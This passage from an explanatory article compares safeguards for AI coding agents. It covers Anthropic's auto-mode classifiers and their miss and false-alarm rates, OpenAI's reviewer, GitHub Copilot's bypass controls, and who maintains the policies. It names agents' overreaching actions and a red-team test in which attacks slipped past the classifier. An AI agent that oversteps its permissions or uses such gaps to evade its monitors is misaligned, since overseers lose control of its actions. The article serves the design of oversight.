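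Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a separate rate for bad packages. Auto mode's classifier gets no tool output, so it would not receive a registry page that the agent had looked up, and it may have little more to go on than a person who sees only the command. OpenAI's reviewer can look things up itself, but according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* it rarely does. A separate check of the package's age would be more dependable than either.

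### Who writes the rules

All of these checks depend on decisions people made earlier. Someone approved the packages on the list, chose seven days instead of two, and decided which urgent fixes could skip the wait. Hillah and colleagues let users of their detector set the thresholds. As an example, they suggest sending packages above 20% to a person and blocking those above 90%.

Designing the classifiers involves such decisions too. With only its first stage, auto mode would block 850 of every 10,000 harmless actions and miss 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding the second stage reduces the false alarms to 40 but raises the misses to 17%. Anthropic chose to use both stages, presumably because people would turn off a tool that interrupted them as often as the first stage alone would. That is reasonable, but a bank might prefer the first stage alone for changes to its payment system.

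In auto mode, customers can describe which systems they trust, what to block and what to exempt, while Anthropic controls the instructions for interpreting actions. One default exemption covers packages that the project already lists, so whoever maintains that list also decides what the agent may install. Companies can add "hard deny" rules, which block an action even when a user asks for it. Codex lets a company replace part of OpenAI's policy, and the company's version takes precedence over an individual developer's.

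Administrators can also limit what developers can turn off. In June, GitHub introduced a setting that stops developers from skipping Copilot's permission prompts altogether (*Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026). In Copilot's command-line tool, a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that allows it, even if the developer has chosen to allow everything.

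Task responsibility therefore moves from the developer who answers a prompt to whoever maintains the policy. A large company may have a security team with time to do this. A developer working alone has to write the policy too, or accept the toolmaker's defaults and still be responsible for them under the toolmaker's terms.

### Complacency one level up

One objection is that automatic checks only move the complacency elsewhere. An administrator may set a waiting period once and never review it, or approve requests for exceptions as automatically as developers approve commands. Developers may read even less if they know a classifier is running. When a decision returns to a person after three blocks, that person hasn't been following the work, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about in 1983.

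Some evidence supports this objection. An allow-rule is a small policy, and many Claude Code users have written rules that let an agent run almost anything. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote rules in advance blocked fewer overreaching actions than people who judged each action. A bad policy also does more harm than a single bad approval, because it applies to everyone who works under it.

A few deliberate decisions are arguably easier to make well than hundreds of responses to permission prompts. An administrator can take a week over a policy, ask a colleague to review it, and test it on last month's installations before it takes effect. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. This is consistent with the idea that people think harder about larger and rarer decisions, but doesn't prove it.

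People can also improve a policy by testing it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial cases, and Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen the classifier. Across those cases and a second set that Anthropic had not seen, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Testing can't fix a developer's loss of attention after dozens of prompts in the same way. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people's performance fell as sessions got longer, while auto mode's stayed level.

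Having people review only the exceptions to a policy works best when exceptions are rare. Suppose a team of ten uses tools that name 3,600 packages a year. Looking at each name for a minute would take 60 hours. If the team instead spent eight hours a year on its policy, and 2% of the packages needed an exception, it would have 72 requests to review. At 20 minutes each, these would take 24 hours, bringing the total to 32. The team would spend about half as long overall and give each unusual package 20 times as much attention. If 20% needed an exception, the team would have 720 requests, or about three every working day. These would take 240 hours, and the person handling them would soon be under pressure to simply approve them.

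An instruction to a classifier to block "untrusted code" leaves more room for error than a seven-day wait, so whoever wrote it needs to check periodically what the classifier has let through. Exceptions need review too. An exception that expires after a month forces somebody to decide again, while a permanent one can stay in place after nobody remembers the reason for it.
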